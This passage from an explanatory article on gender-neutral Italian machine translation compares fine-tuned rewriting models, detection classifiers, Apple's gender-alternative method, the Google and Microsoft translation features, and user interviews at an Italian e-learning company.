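GPT-4.1 runs on OpenAI's servers, so it doesn't suit organisations that must keep their texts private. The researchers therefore trained six smaller models, with 8 to 14 billion parameters, using the artificial sentence pairs that GPT-3.5 had helped write for the earlier classifier. In some pairs, the neutral sentence differed from the gendered one in more than gender, so they tried two versions of the data:

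| Training data | Pairs | Average BERTScore | Effect on the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 162,778 | 0.904 | Large gains in neutrality, but meaning below the human range |
| Most similar half | 81,389 | 0.970 | Meaning within the human range, but small gains in neutrality, or losses for two models |

With all the pairs, four of the six models neutralised more sentences than the best prompted open model, Llama 3.3 70B, which is at least five times their size. But they sometimes added content. With the filtered pairs, they stayed closer to the original but often kept its gendered wording.

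Filtering by BERTScore had favoured pairs with few changes, but many good neutral sentences need extensive rewording. After filtered training, BERTScore and a second measure, BARTScore, ranked the outputs much less consistently (a rank correlation of 0.68, compared with 0.91). Piergentili concludes that the models had partly learned to raise their BERTScore. Using training pairs that people had checked for meaning would be better than setting a stricter cut-off.

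### Finding the sentences to rewrite

A rewriter can be expensive to run, and using it on every sentence risks making good ones worse. Piergentili therefore tested detection separately, on 750 gendered sentences, 750 neutral ones and 400 that mention no people. The Italian classifier, with only 0.11 billion parameters, had the best overall accuracy, 85.6%. Among the language models tested, Qwen3 32B did best.

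| Sentences | Classifier correct | Qwen3 32B correct |
|---|---|---|
| Gendered | 77% | 82% |
| Neutral | 90% | 78% |
| No people | 95% | 96% |

The Qwen3 figures are for a prompt with a separate label for sentences without people, which made it better at spotting gendered ones.

Gendered sentences that the classifier misses are never rewritten. If the classifier flagged 77 of 100 gendered sentences and GPT-4.1 neutralised 89% of those, about 68 would end up neutral. The estimate is rough because sentences that are hard to detect may also be hard to rewrite. It is close to the 65 to 70% that GPT-4 achieved when asked for a neutral translation directly, so adding a second step doesn't guarantee a better result.

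### Letting users choose between versions

Another approach is to show users several versions. *Generating Gender Alternatives in Machine Translation* (Garg, Gheini and colleagues, 2024) describes a method developed at Apple that lets users choose each person's gender separately. In "The secretary was angry with the boss", each person could be a man or a woman, which gives four Spanish translations. A sentence with *n* people of unknown gender has 2ⁿ versions.

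Their model doesn't write all of these out. It produces one translation with a choice wherever gender matters:

(El secretario / La secretaria) estaba (enojado / enojada) con (el jefe / la jefa)

It also links each choice to a person in the English text. The first two pairs refer to the secretary, so choosing *La secretaria* also selects *enojada* ("angry"). If the English specifies someone's gender, the model should offer no choice for that person.

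The researchers had about 50,000 training examples for each of five languages, which wasn't enough for good results, so they built a program that added masculine and feminine choices to ordinary translations. It found people of unknown gender, created all-masculine and all-feminine versions, merged the two and linked the differences to the English. The table shows results for the final model. Italian wasn't one of the five languages, so the model's Italian training examples came entirely from this program.

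| | German | Spanish | French | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences needing a choice that got one | 87.5% | 92.0% | 86.7% | 89.4% |
| Offered choices that the sentence needed | 86.7% | 94.3% | 87.3% | 93.7% |
| Expected word pairs found | 55.6% | 66.4% | 67.3% | 50.9% |
| Pairs linked to the right person | 94.2% | 92.5% | 92.5% | 94.6% |

The model was good at identifying when to offer a choice, but found only half to two thirds of the expected word pairs. Some of the missing pairs were probably worded differently from the single reference translation used for scoring. Ordinary translation quality fell by at most 0.7 BLEU points across the six languages tested, and the model needed no extra computing steps when translating.

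A fully neutral translation would count as a failure in this test, because it contains no masculine and feminine forms to choose between.

### What a neutral option would need

Garg and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't produce neutral translations, but suggest that it could with suitable data, such as lists of neutral terms. Such lists might be enough for words like *contento/contenta*, which Spanish can replace with the neutral *feliz*, but they wouldn't be enough when the neutral version needs a different sentence structure.

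With masculine forms for both the speaker and the friends, the earlier sentence about being surrounded by friends is *Mi piace essere circondato dai miei amici*. If only the speaker becomes neutral, it could become *Mi piace avere i miei amici intorno a me* ("I like having my friends around me"). This changes the words before and after the phrase for the friends, and also changes the phrase itself from *dai miei amici* to *i miei amici*. The wording for the friends now depends on the choice made for the speaker, so a simple list of alternatives at each position can't represent the options.

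Garg and colleagues also require the versions to differ only in gender endings, so that no other difference in wording can carry bias. Adding a neutral option would require relaxing this rule. With a third option per person, the number of combinations for n people would rise from 2ⁿ to 3ⁿ, or from four to nine for two people. It would be more practical to generate the neutral version separately, for one person at a time, when a user asks for it.

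### What Google and Microsoft offer

Google Translate shows feminine and masculine versions of some words, phrases and sentences, according to Google's help page. It lists them alphabetically by label, so English-speaking users see "feminine" first. The feature is available in more languages for single words than for sentences. The page doesn't mention a neutral version, although Google wrote at the feature's launch in 2018 that it was already thinking about non-binary gender.

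Offering a masculine and a feminine version at least shows users that they have a choice. But someone translating a notice about a doctor of unknown gender may need a single sentence, and both versions would state a gender.

*Translate (2025-10-01-preview)*, a documentation page for Microsoft's developer translation service, lists "female", "male" and "neutral" as possible settings for the target gender. A table on the page gives the expected results for the first two, but not for "neutral". Developers therefore can't tell from the page whether this setting produces reworded Spanish or just leaves the choice to the system.

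The "female" and "male" settings override the source, so if the setting is "female", the expected translation is female even when the source text is about a man. This is useful if the developer knows something the text doesn't show, but it would be wrong for a text about several people of different genders.

The page also has an example in which the developer did not choose a gender. In "Doctor is available next Monday", "Doctor" becomes *La médica* in Spanish but *Der Arzt* in German, so the same doctor is a woman in one language and a man in the other. *Hay consulta médica el próximo lunes* ("There are doctor's appointments next Monday") would avoid specifying the doctor's gender in Spanish.

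The gender setting uses a large language model, so developers need an additional Microsoft service. All of this describes a preview version and may have changed.

Bing's feature for gendered alternatives creates several rewrites of a translation and uses Microsoft's translation model to score each one against the source. This is a useful safeguard because a rewrite that contradicts a gendered word in the source, such as "herself", should get a low score. The scores could be misleading for neutral wording, though, since translation models tend to favour gendered wording.

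### What staff at Piazza Copernico wanted

Piazza Copernico, an Italian company that produces online courses for businesses and institutions, worked with Piergentili on a tool for making Italian text gender-neutral. Three employees (a manager, a software developer and a content designer who writes courses) then answered written questions separately.

All three wanted the tool to mark possible problems and suggest alternatives rather than change text automatically. The content designer imagined "a silent assistant that observes, signals, and suggests". The developer added that the tool should explain why it marked a phrase, so that users wouldn't have to trust it blindly and less experienced writers could learn from it.

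Their other requests were more practical:

- **Manager:** adapt the tool to clients' own diversity guidelines, and use local models for sensitive material.
- **Developer:** build it into the programs that staff already use, let it handle many requests at once, and keep the prompts and model open to changes.
- **Content designer:** leave the final decision and the creative responsibility to the author.

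They also chose from lists of possible benefits and risks, and nobody picked saving time. The manager and the content designer both picked a lower risk of publishing non-inclusive text as a benefit, but they also worried that unsuitable rewrites might go unnoticed. That worry is reasonable, because a fluent sentence with a slightly different meaning is easy to approve.

Three people at one company can't represent all users, and they described an ideal tool, not measured results. The company had also preferred suggestions to automatic changes from the start of the project. Piergentili tested the models on parliamentary sentences, so their performance on the company's courses is unknown.

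Suggestions can also annoy people. Piergentili cites the backlash when Google Docs began suggesting inclusive wording and users found many of the suggestions unnecessary or too broad. A company could reduce the annoyance by letting each writer turn the suggestions off.

### Which route suits which user?

The two routes have different weaknesses:

| | Ask for a neutral translation | Translate first, then rewrite |
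|---|---|---|
| Source information | The model has the English | Lost unless the rewriter also gets the English |
| Typical errors | Gendered wording even after recognising that neutral is needed | Missed sentences, removal of gender that the English states, changes in meaning |
| User control | Usually one finished version | The user can compare versions and reject a change |
| Cost | A large model for every sentence | A large model only for flagged sentences, plus time for checking |

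The most serious problem with rewriting is that it loses source information, but this is also the easiest problem to fix, because the rewriter can take the English as a second input, as GPT-4 did in the tests on translation into English. Nobody seems to have tested a complete system of this kind for Italian on both halves of mGeNTE, which would show whether it keeps *la fondatrice* as well as replacing *i volontari*. Mainardi, Garcea and Barrón-Cedeño (2025) rewrote gendered Italian translations of ambiguous English sentences, but into non-binary forms rather than standard wording.

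The two-step route is better for a professional translator, who reads both languages and can see whether *chi ha fatto volontariato* fits the text. A tool that marks *i volontari* and offers two or three replacements would save the translator from having to think of them, without hiding what changed.

Someone who doesn't read Italian can't judge those replacements, but may well know whether the doctor in the text is a woman. It would make more sense to ask that user in English, "Is the doctor a man or a woman, or do you not know?" The system could then use Garg and colleagues' links between English nouns and translated words to apply the answer to the translation, and could use neutral wording if the user doesn't know.

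When software translates a web page automatically, nobody is there to choose the wording, so the software uses the developer's default. In principle, the best default is to keep any gender the source states and use neutral wording elsewhere. At current error rates, though, developers should still keep the ordinary translation available, because readers can more easily correct for a masculine form that the source doesn't support than for a sentence that has lost its meaning.
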